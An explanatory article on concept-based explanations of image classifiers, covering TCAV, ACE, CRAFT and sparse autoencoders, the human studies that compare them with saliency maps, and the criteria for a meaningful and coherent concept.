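# Meaningful and coherent concepts in explanations of AI models

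## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output in terms of units that a person can recognise, such as a striped texture, a car wheel or a police logo. Researchers developed the approach mainly on image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort photographs into categories. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and computes a category using millions of numbers that no programmer chose. Many explanation methods score individual pixels, but concept-based methods measure how strongly the network's output depends on each larger unit that recurs across many photographs.

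As a working definition, a concept is a unit of explanation that groups many examples a person could see as one thing. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found "concept" hard to define precisely, so in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* they listed three desirable properties instead: a concept should be meaningful to people, coherent as a group of examples, and important to the model's prediction.

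### One photograph, two explanations

When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a police van, it computes a score for every category and returns the category with the highest score. A feature attribution explains this one prediction by giving each input element (a pixel in an image, a word in a text) a number for its effect on the "police van" score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method for images, which is to take the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel's value. This derivative is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods blank out, blur or shuffle parts of the input and record how the score changes.

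A saliency map shows these numbers as an image. For the van, the map might be bright around the lower edge of the bodywork and along one side panel. The viewer has to work out what the bright patches stand for. A patch over the wheel could reflect the tyre, the round outline, or the contrast between dark rubber and pale road. Each map also covers only one photograph. Kim and colleagues describe two cat pictures, one with brighter ears on its map than the other, and ask how anyone could tell from them how much ears matter for "cat" in general. They also ran an experiment in which people did poorly at interpreting saliency maps.

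Ghorbani and colleagues explained the same category by concepts. They took Inception-V3, a widely used classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and used a program to extract recurring image pieces from 50 photographs per category. They found that the tyre and the police logo were important for police vans, while asphalt was unimportant even though it appeared in almost every police van photograph. Such an explanation separates what is common in the pictures from what affects the classifier's score. Unlike the saliency map, however, it describes police vans as a category rather than the particular van in the photograph, which may have no visible logo.

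### Layers, activations and directions

To measure how much a tyre matters, we first have to find something inside the network that corresponds to tyres. A neural network computes in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, typically replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the resulting number on. This number is the unit's activation for the given input. For each photograph, a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each unit.

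For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours examining individual units of an older image classifier, InceptionV1. In early layers they found units that respond to edges and curves, and in later layers units that respond to wheels, floppy ears or dog heads. One unit fairly late in the network responds to cars because its incoming weights are strong for wheels in the lower part of its field of view and for windows in the upper part. *Zoom In* acknowledges that researchers disagreed about how far such interpretations can be trusted.

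A concept can correspond to a single unit or to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. Suppose a layer has only three units, and a photograph produces the activations (2, 0, 5). The photograph's value along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. If photographs with tyres have high values along this direction and photographs without them have low values, the direction can stand for "tyre" and is called a concept vector. The choice of layer matters. When Kim and colleagues tested how well a straight boundary could separate images of a concept from random images, it separated colours well throughout the network, while it separated objects and people better in later layers.

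### From examples to a score: TCAV

Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses examples to find a vector for a concept, then measures how sensitive a category's score is to that vector. For the tyre and the police van, the method works as follows.

1. An analyst collects images that show tyres, and a second set of random images. Small sets can suffice: for one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
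2. The analyst feeds both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier, trained on these activations, finds a flat boundary with the tyre images on one side and the random images on the other, as far as possible.
4. The normal of that boundary, the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the tyre side, becomes the concept vector.
5. For each photograph of a police van, the analyst computes whether the "police van" score would rise if the photograph's activations moved a tiny step along the concept vector.
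6. The TCAV score is the fraction of police van photographs for which the answer is yes.

The fifth step is to compute a directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, which measures how sensitive the "police van" score is to the concept for photograph *x*. Here *f(x)* is the activations that the photograph produces at the chosen layer, *h* is the part of the network that turns those activations into the score, and *v* is the concept vector. In the three-unit layer, suppose the concept vector is again (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the score's gradient for one photograph is (1, 3, −0.5). The sensitivity is 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs with a positive sensitivity, so if 45 of 50 photographs have one, the TCAV score is 45/50 = 0.9.

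A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the category's score for almost every photograph. A score near 0 means that the step almost always lowers it, and a concept with no consistent effect scores about 0.5. The calculation uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so sensitivities of 0.2 and 20 count equally, and two concepts that both score 0.9 may differ greatly in how much they change the output. The calculation also does not check whether a given photograph contains the concept, such as a tyre.

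Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. The test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer. In the remaining results, "striped" was always the most important concept.

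The repetition is necessary because the same concept in the same model can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next when only the random images differ, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved that the variance of the concept vector shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The score, however, may keep fluctuating however large N becomes, because some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny shift in the vector flips its sign. Averaging over independent runs reduces this fluctuation, and a TCAV score from a single run therefore deserves little weight. A simpler way to compute the vector is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. This is about 46 times faster, according to a measurement that Wenkmann and Garreau cite, and they found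 that the variance of the resulting vector shrinks in a similar way.

A concept vector represents whatever separates the two sets of images used to build it, which may not be what the person who collected them had in mind. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank photographs of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau also review earlier work in which the vector for a single concept changed with the layer and with the concept's position in the image.

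### Supplied and discovered concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody supplies. Ghorbani and colleagues regarded this as its main weakness, since the list of possible concepts is endless and people may pick the wrong ones. In their basketball example, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked contained a jersey. An analyst who had supplied "ball", "hoop" and "wooden floor" would have missed the jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, cuts photographs into pieces, groups similar pieces, and then applies the TCAV score to each group.

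The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling supplied concepts "supervised" and discovered concepts "unsupervised". Researchers use supplied concepts to check whether a network encodes something specified in advance, and discovered concepts to try to find out what the network has learned. The two kinds of concept can be mathematically identical. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show that leading methods of both kinds produce sets of directions in activation space and differ in how they select them.

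The intended meaning of a supplied concept is known in advance. Somebody gathered the tyre pictures because they show tyres, although the resulting vector may not represent tyres. A discovered concept starts as an unnamed cluster of image pieces, or as one numbered unit among thousands, so its meaning has to be tested separately. It may correspond to tyres, to a mix of tyres and manhole covers, or to nothing that a person would recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues warn that things which are similar for the network may not be similar for people. Rocchi and colleagues stress that many different sets of directions can reproduce a network's activations equally well, and that the reproduction error does not show which set is meaningful.

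### Units, features and their examples

Many of a network's units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to find discovered concepts in individual units. (A monosemantic unit responds to one thing.) Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle trait, they generated images that activate the unit as strongly as possible, and found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has units by spreading each over several units. In InceptionV1, one layer has a pure car unit, but the next has none and carries the car signal in units that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart, provided cars and dogs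 rarely appear together. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports the same difficulty for networks that process text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network used to undo this mixing. It is trained to represent the activations of one layer of the model with a few active units out of a large set, and to rebuild the original activations accurately from those few. Sparsity comes either from penalizing the total activity of the SAE's units or from keeping only the K largest values and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used K = 20 on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, with SAEs from 1 to 64 times as wide as the original layer. One of CLIP's own units responded to objects as different as cellphones and rulers, whereas one SAE unit responded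 to parrots. Each SAE unit has its own direction in the model's activation space, much as a concept vector does, but no one specifies it beforehand. Researchers call such a unit or direction a feature, and it takes testing to find out whether a feature is also a concept for people. Some features look very specific. The car-related ones in *ConceptScope* (2025), for example, include seat belts, bumpers, rear-view mirrors and grills. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found less overlap between concepts in SAEs than in the original model, but polysemantic units remained.

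A feature has no label, so researchers usually illustrate it with its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) follow this standard procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, using an SAE with 8,192 units on the image-processing part of Gemma 3, a Google model that handles both images and text. For each unit, they average its activation over all positions in an image, rank a large collection of images by that average, and keep the top five. A person or another AI model then looks for what the five images have in common.

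The five images that activate a feature most strongly can mislead because they show the feature at its clearest. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), descriptions of units matched the top 0.1 percent of images well, but images sampled from the top 1 and 5 percent often showed quite different things. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a similar pattern with text in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. People could pick out an example that didn't belong 78 percent of the time when the other examples were a feature's strongest, but 65 percent of the time when they came from its whole range.

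The other problem is that a feature's top images can share content that the feature doesn't respond to. Ferrando and colleagues show a feature for tangled branches whose top images also contain birds, and its automatic description was "bird perched on a branch". They produced a second description by adding the feature's direction to the activations for a blank white image and having the language model describe the result. That description mentioned only branches and berries. Among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most, more than 40 percent of the descriptions based on top images with a heat map of the feature's activity named an animal where the blank-image description named a background. Covering the inactive parts of each image cut that share to below 8 percent.

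## Are concepts easier for people than highlighted pixels?

The main argument for concepts is that a saliency map, like the one with a bright patch over the police van's wheel, marks a place but doesn't identify the property that matters there. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as having the "where" without the "what". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". An ordinary saliency map did not explain the mistake. The paper's method, also called CRAFT, finds concepts automatically and maps where each one occurs. It traced the label to "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and to "ski pants", which people wear while clearing snow.

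Pixel scores are also hard to turn into a general rule, since each map covers only one photograph. Kim and colleagues add that explanations of single predictions can contradict each other within one category, and that viewers cannot choose which properties a map highlights, whereas with TCAV they choose the concept.

Another argument for concepts is that people already think in categories such as "wheel" and "striped". Kim and colleagues describe an explanation as a translation from a network's pixel values and activations into human concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues add that saliency maps are open to confirmation bias. A person who expects the classifier to use ears can usually find some highlighted pixels near the ears. Concepts do not remove this danger. Fel and colleagues warn that the classifier may not use a concept that makes sense to a person, and a familiar name may make the mistake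 harder to notice.

Whether concepts are easier for people than highlighted pixels depends on what a study measures. It might measure whether people prefer an explanation, predict the model's output better after studying it, or make better decisions with its help. One of these outcomes can occur without the others. For example, a person can like an explanation that misrepresents the model, or learn to predict the model's mistakes without getting better at the task itself.

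### What people read into saliency maps

Kim and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks whose behaviour they could check. They wrote a caption into each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to classify by the object or by the word. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see which it had relied on, since a network that relied on the words would do badly.

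Fifty online workers saw saliency maps for two of these situations, one with captions that were always right and one with captions that were always random. Each worker did six tasks on a single network, covering three categories and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

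The workers correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important to the network only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong one. For cabs with reliable captions, they rated the caption as more important, although the network relied mainly on the image of the cab. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

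Ghorbani and colleagues later described this experiment as showing that people confidently find evidence for "completely contradicting conclusions" in identical explanations. The original figures support only the weaker claim that people performed close to chance and their confidence did not reflect this. The experiment also did not compare saliency maps with concepts as explanations for people, because no participant saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared the scores directly with the networks' behaviour and found a close match. This is evidence that the scores were faithful in a setting where the experimenters already knew which two concepts to test.

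### Predicting the model's output

Colin and colleagues built a benchmark around the stricter standard that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new images, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one explanation method or a comparison group. The procedure had three rounds.

1. The participant studies five images, each with the classifier's label and, in most groups, an explanation.
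2. The participant sees seven new images without explanations and predicts the classifier's label for each.
3. The experimenters divide the group's accuracy by that of people who trained on the same images without explanations.

The resulting ratio is called Utility. If people correctly predict 84 percent of the labels after studying explanations and 60 percent without them, the Utility is 84/60 = 1.4. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. People don't see explanations during the test, because an explanation could give away the label without teaching them anything about the classifier. A control group received maps that depended only on the image, not on the classifier, to check whether any added picture would make people pay closer attention.

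The benchmark has three scenarios, each with about 240 participants in eight groups. In the first, a classifier separates huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier separates leaves of two plant families that can't be told apart by outline, so a layperson has to learn to use veins or leaf edges. The third uses kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. In the husky and wolf scenario and the fox scenario, the experimenters chose images so that half of the classifier's labels were wrong and participants could not rely only on knowing the animals.

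Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods. Three of them significantly outperformed the no-explanation control group on huskies and wolves, and three did so on leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so on both. None helped with the foxes. Fel and colleagues then ran the same benchmark on CRAFT and on ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues' method for discovering concepts. They also tested a version of CRAFT that showed only the concepts, without the maps of where each concept occurred in an image. The table compares the Utility scores of these concept methods with those of the control group and three saliency methods.

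| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map, unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain pixel derivatives) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people who had studied full CRAFT explanations correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the classifier's labels over the three rounds, compared with 82 percent for Grad-CAM and 62 percent without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT beat the best saliency method by about one percentage point, which is too small a difference to mean much with groups of around 30 people.

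Concepts alone account for only a small part of CRAFT's advantage. In each of the first two scenarios, CRAFT without its maps scored about the same as the best saliency method, and ACE scored lower. The clear improvement came from showing people both the concept and its location. These results support adding concepts to highlighted pixels more than replacing the pixels with concepts.

The fox results are a problem for the "where but not what" argument. When Colin and colleagues investigated why saliency maps fail there, they found that Utility tended to be lower when the maps highlighted similar regions in the two categories. Neither low faithfulness nor the visual complexity of the maps explained the failure. By a common measure of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels and records how far the score drops, the more faithful maps were if anything slightly less useful. Kit foxes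 and red foxes have similar ears and snouts, so pointing at these parts is of little use, and Colin and colleagues concluded that people needed the missing "what". CRAFT was designed to supply it, but people who used CRAFT predicted the fox labels no better than people with no explanation. Either its concepts were too coarse to capture the relevant difference, or the missing "what" was not the main obstacle. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, considers another possibility, that the classifier's strategy is too unlike human reasoning, in which case the remedy would be to train the model differently.

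*VisionLogic* (2025) uses the same design. Participants study images, explanations and predictions, then predict from images alone, while a control group never sees an explanation.

### Concepts against plain examples

In the Utility benchmark, people without explanations saw only fifteen training images, in no helpful order. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared concepts with a stronger baseline, a grid of 50 images in five columns, ordered from those the classifier confidently assigned to one category to those it confidently assigned to the other. Viewers can compare the columns and look for what changes between them, without any information from inside the network.

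The study's images show two invented animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Because a program draws the animals, the experimenters could change one attribute at a time and record the effect on the classifier. Changing the leg position reversed the classifier's decision in about 42 percent of cases, and changing the colour did so in about 7 percent. Colour and block shape had a consistent effect on the classifier's score, since the experimenters had made both correlate with the categories in the training images. Background colour and body posture had no consistent effect.

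The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 gave valid responses. One group saw the grid. Another saw concepts discovered by a program, each illustrated by five images with the relevant regions highlighted. The third saw counterfactuals, versions of an image altered step by step to change the classifier's score. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The grid group was right 80.8 percent of the time and the counterfactual group 84.5 percent, which is not a significant difference. The concept group was right about 32 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

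A score so far below chance means that the concepts misled people. More than four in five of the concept group judged the background relevant, and more than half judged the legs irrelevant. Their written answers suggest that this happened because many expected a relevant attribute to have its own complete and consistent highlight, but the highlights usually covered the whole animal. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no highlighted region can separate them. One participant reasoned that if the animal was highlighted, the cause could be its colour, shape or rotation.

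Critics find this same weakness in saliency maps, and it arises here because participants saw the concepts as highlighted regions without names. Sixt and colleagues had predicted the poor result for this reason before collecting the data. They also designed the images to be difficult for such methods, and the discovered concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (between 0.21 and 0.34), so better concepts might have produced a better result. No group saw saliency maps, so the study does not compare concepts with highlighted pixels, but it does show that an explanation can do worse than a well-arranged set of examples.

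### How many concepts, and from which dataset?

Named concepts avoid the problem of overlapping regions, but people have to recognise them in the picture. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that add up weighted concepts in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. A bed counts towards "bedroom", for instance, and other objects count for or against it. They recruited 125 people online and split them into four groups. Three groups were given 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, and the fourth saw ten example images for each category instead. For each of ten photographs, people in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see. An interface turned the ticks into scores for four possible categories, and the participants chose the category they thought the model had predicted.

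With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7 percent of those present in a photograph. This fell to 61.0 percent with 16 concepts and 56.8 percent with 32, while the median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Mistakes in ticking concepts carried over into the scores, so the top-scoring category matched the model's prediction only 64.8 percent of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6 percent with 32. People who saw example images were right 60.0 percent of the time and took 12 seconds. The standard deviation across individuals was 22 to 30 percentage points, so a lead of under five points is weak evidence for concepts. The design also favoured concepts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation, given correct ticks, would yield the model's answer.

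Many methods draw on far more concepts than this. Broden, a common collection of labelled images, has over 1,190. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to weigh simplicity against the share of predictions that an explanation gets right, 82 percent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. They recommend an upper limit of 32. That limit reflects what people preferred more than how well they performed, since recognition had already fallen noticeably at 16 concepts.

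The list of concepts also depends on which labelled dataset is used. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, "dog" was important only with Pascal. A method that names individual units gave very different names to 60 of 123 units when the dataset changed, including one that went from "pool table" to "horse".

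TCAV's concept vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two datasets' vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, although each vector separated its concept from other images reasonably well within its own dataset. They suspect the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. They advise choosing a dataset that resembles the model's training data. A user who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether "dog" reflects the model or the images used to examine it.

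Ramaswamy and colleagues raise another doubt about such lists. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first detects the fixtures and then infers the room. But when they trained simple classifiers on a network's activations, concepts were often harder to detect than the categories they were supposed to explain. Median precision, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene categories. All five main concepts for "bathroom" were harder to detect than bathrooms. An explanation that is easy to read may therefore list concepts that only accompany the category.

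### Recognising and liking an explanation

Concepts do somewhat better in preference studies, but the results are mixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite work in which people preferred concepts to heat maps and to example images because concepts resembled their own way of reasoning. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reviews several comparisons, and people favoured concept explanations in only some of them.

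Some studies test only whether people recognise a concept. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, judged which candidates were recognisable, and described those in one or two words. Tests like this can identify obscure concepts, but they don't measure whether people who recognise a concept know how the model will use it.

Favourable ratings may also reward the wrong quality. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. Each judgement came with a "concept" in the form of five image snippets, supposedly showing what the system had detected. Müller made all the snippets by hand in order to control how well they matched the scene. For a photograph of a person walking on the tracks, they might show one of the following:

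- people walking on tracks, a precise match;
- people doing various things on tracks, a generalisation that keeps what makes the scene dangerous;
- people standing on tracks, a consistent error about the action;
- people walking in various places, on or off the tracks;
- people who merely wear similar clothes.

Müller expected people to value the generalisation as highly as the precise match, since a system that recognises danger should not depend on whether a person is walking or standing. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system's performance at 62.8 on average for precise concepts and 54.8 for generalisations. The consistent error about the action received 56.6, which is not significantly different from the rating for generalisations. Ratings fell to 39.9 when the snippets no longer showed the relation to the tracks and to 31.9 when only the clothing matched.

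People were thus sensitive to errors relevant to the danger, but they did not distinguish a useful generalisation from a mistake about the action. Many complained that the snippets were too varied. Müller suggests that they may have overlooked the actions, which appeared in only 39 percent of the names they gave the concepts, or may have assumed that the system was supposed to find the most similar pictures. In either case, people can rate a set of near-identical examples higher than a varied set that represents a broader and more useful concept. The study had 33 participants and used no real model, so it gives reason for caution about ratings but does not measure how any existing method performs.

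### Deciding with the model's help

Furby and colleagues tested whether concepts improve people's decisions. They used concept bottleneck models, networks that first estimate human-defined concepts and then compute the final label from those estimates. Users can inspect the estimates and, in some versions, adjust them with sliders to see how the label changes. In the larger of two studies, 104 laypeople played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The players were split into eight groups, half with an accurate model and half with one that made more mistakes.

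Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the suggested move (91.0 versus 84.6 percent with the accurate model, and 81.4 versus 78.1 percent with the flawed one). The combined difference is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test), and the groups averaged only 13 people. Players who saw concepts also agreed with the model more often. No group received saliency maps without concepts, so the study compares concepts only with no explanation.

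Players who used the sliders agreed with the model more, but Furby and colleagues found no significant improvement in their moves. In earlier automated tests, a model's labels became more accurate when a program replaced its wrong concept estimates with the true values. When people made the changes, the concept estimates usually improved but the labels mostly did not. This is probably because the model weights the concepts differently than a person would, so correcting a concept does not affect the label as the person expects.

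In the smaller study, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions. The model labeled 70 percent of the images correctly. When the experts didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, which suggests that they trusted it too much. When they did use them, they agreed with its original label 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped the experts adjust their trust, but the experts may have used them mainly when they already doubted the label. Their diagnoses were about equally accurate whether they used the sliders (78.6 percent) or not (78.0 percent).

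## What makes a concept meaningful and coherent?

Some of the failures in these studies, such as Sixt and colleagues' ambiguous highlights, came from the particular concepts, not from the idea of explaining by concepts. To tell a bad concept from a bad method, researchers need a standard for concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues proposed one in 2019. It has three criteria:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept makes sense on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with the concept. A single pixel usually fails, while a group of pixels that shows a texture or an object part can pass.
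- Coherence (the paper writes "coherency"): the examples look similar to each other and different from the examples of other concepts. All examples of "black and white striped" have black and white stripes.
- Importance: the model needs the concept to be present in order to predict the category correctly.

Ghorbani and colleagues offer the list in place of a definition and call it "a good starting point". Philosophers and psychologists have not agreed on a definition either. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) describes disputes over whether concepts are mental representations, abstract entities or abilities. According to the review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, researchers who explain image classifiers also use the word in several ways. Some mean anything that ordinary language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Others mean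 a meaningful region of an image, and researchers in symbolic AI mean a logical predicate whose meaning comes from its relations to other predicates.

One definition in the review counts something as a concept only if it is important to the model's decision. Asphalt, which barely affected the classifier's score for police vans, would then not count as a concept in that explanation. If importance is a separate criterion, a researcher can say that asphalt is a clear concept that the classifier does not rely on. Importance also concerns the model, whereas meaningfulness and coherence concern people who look at examples. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object to be predicted is necessary and the background colour is not. That is true of a good classifier, but the one that told huskies from wolves by the snow relied on the background.

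### One example and many people

Meaningfulness requires both that an example make sense to people and that they agree on what it means. Either condition can hold without the other. Almost everyone can make sense of a cropped picture of a wheel, yet one person may take it to mean "wheel", another "motorbike" and another "rubber". A small piece of grey speckle means nothing by itself, but people who see forty such pieces next to the street photographs they came from will probably agree on "asphalt".

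Whether people agree depends on who is asked. Laurence and Margolis cite the logician Gottlob Frege's example that a painter, a rider and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name "Bucephalus", Alexander the Great's horse. Similarly, a patch of skin that dermatologists can name immediately may look like just a brown smudge to everyone else. The 2019 criterion refers only to "different individuals", so anyone who applies it must decide whom the explanation is for.

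People can also agree on a description that is wrong. The top images for Ferrando and colleagues' tangled-branches feature contained birds, so viewers could easily have agreed on "bird". For this reason, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, test whether independent descriptions of a feature resemble each other and whether each one fits the image regions that activate the feature. They also record how confident people are. Low agreement with low confidence suggests that a feature is ambiguous, while a confident description that fits the images badly suggests a misreading. The 2019 criterion does not test whether descriptions fit the images, so a shared misreading would satisfy it. Even that test might not reveal that "bird" is wrong, though, because the images do contain birds.

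### Likeness within, difference between

Coherence also has two parts: examples of the same concept should be alike, and they should differ from examples of other concepts. A method that returns the same concept several times can do well on the first part but badly on the second. For example, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that, on a task with Twitter posts, an older method called Concept-Shap produced a higher proportion of concepts with a clear meaning, but many of them were redundant.

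The human study in *ConEx* shows a similar split for images. Participants judged concepts from three automatic methods, including ACE and one called MCD. They recognised 62 percent of MCD's concepts and 50 percent of ACE's, a difference that is not statistically significant. But their descriptions of different MCD concepts were more alike than their descriptions of different ACE concepts (average similarity 0.39 against 0.34). When asked to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same category, they chose correctly 34 percent of the time with MCD and 58 percent with ACE. People could apparently recognise what an MCD concept showed and still confuse it with others from the same category.

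How similar a set of examples seems also depends on the collection they come from. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *FaCT* while building a score for concept consistency. They made a fake concept by highlighting random regions of photographs, then compared the regions using DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The average similarity was about 0.0005 across all thousand ImageNet categories, but about 0.40 within a single category. Random pieces of police van photographs, for example, resemble each other because they all come from pictures of police vans. A method that looks for concepts one category at a time, as ACE does, would therefore find considerable similarity even among random regions. The scores in *FaCT* subtract this baseline.

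### Coherent nonsense and meaningful clutter

A group of image pieces can satisfy either meaningfulness or coherence without the other. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Each piece makes sense on its own | The pieces make no sense on their own |
|---|---|---|
| **The pieces look alike** | Fifty tyres | Fifty nearly identical grey-brown blurs |
| **The pieces look different** | A pile of wheels, faces and logos | Fifty unrelated scraps of background |

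A program that groups pieces by similarity risks producing groups of blurs, because the grouping doesn't depend on whether a person can recognize what the pieces show. Even if the blurs in a group are very similar, the explanation "this blur was important" is of little use.

Each piece in the pile of wheels, faces and logos makes sense alone, but people who had to give the whole pile one name would disagree, so it meets only the first condition of meaningfulness. The second condition, agreement about the concept, is also partly a test of coherence, because people find it easier to name a group whose members have something obvious in common. Meaningfulness and coherence are therefore independent when people judge single examples, but less so when they name a group. For example, when Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to name a concept, they showed four pieces together, so a poor result could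 have come from obscure pieces or from a mixed group.

A concept's importance can vary separately from its meaningfulness and coherence, as in the example of asphalt and police vans. But Ghorbani and colleagues report that although ACE sometimes returned incoherent concepts, none were among the five most important for any of the 100 categories they examined. This may reflect how the classifier works, or it may result from the method. An incoherent set of images doesn't give a stable concept vector, and TCAV's score for an unstable vector tends to indicate no consistent effect, even if the network uses the things in those images.

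### One ocean or three?

For one category, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues list this as a drawback because a person might consider them duplicates. They do not determine whether the network represents the surfaces differently or whether "ocean" would be better as a single concept.

The coherence criterion does not settle whether three kinds of ocean surface are one concept or three, because similarity within a concept and difference from other concepts favor different answers. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9 for two pictures of the same kind of surface, 0.7 for two pictures of different ocean surfaces, and 0.2 for a picture of ocean and a picture of sand. With three concepts, the similarity within each is 0.9, only 0.2 more than its similarity to the nearest other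 concept. With one concept, about a third of all pairs show the same kind of surface, so the similarity within it falls to ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.7 ≈ 0.77. The nearest other concept is now sand, so the gap grows to about 0.57. The 2019 wording gives no rule for trading similarity within a concept against difference from other concepts.

We also can't tell whether a concept is meaningful and coherent just from the words people use for it. In the naming exercise, 19 people called one group of image pieces "human" or "person" and 8 called it "face" or "head". If we count by word, they disagreed, but they could equally have agreed on what the pieces showed and disagreed on how specifically to name it.

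Researchers also can't simply adopt the level of detail in an existing list of labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their network's concepts with photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. One concept responded consistently to the blaze on a dog's face, which is a finer detail than the outlined parts, and another to ships' masts, which nobody had outlined. A score based on overlap with the outlines would have marked both as inconsistent. Their concepts also varied in specificity, from "fur", which occurs across many categories of animal, to "Saint Bernard brown fur".

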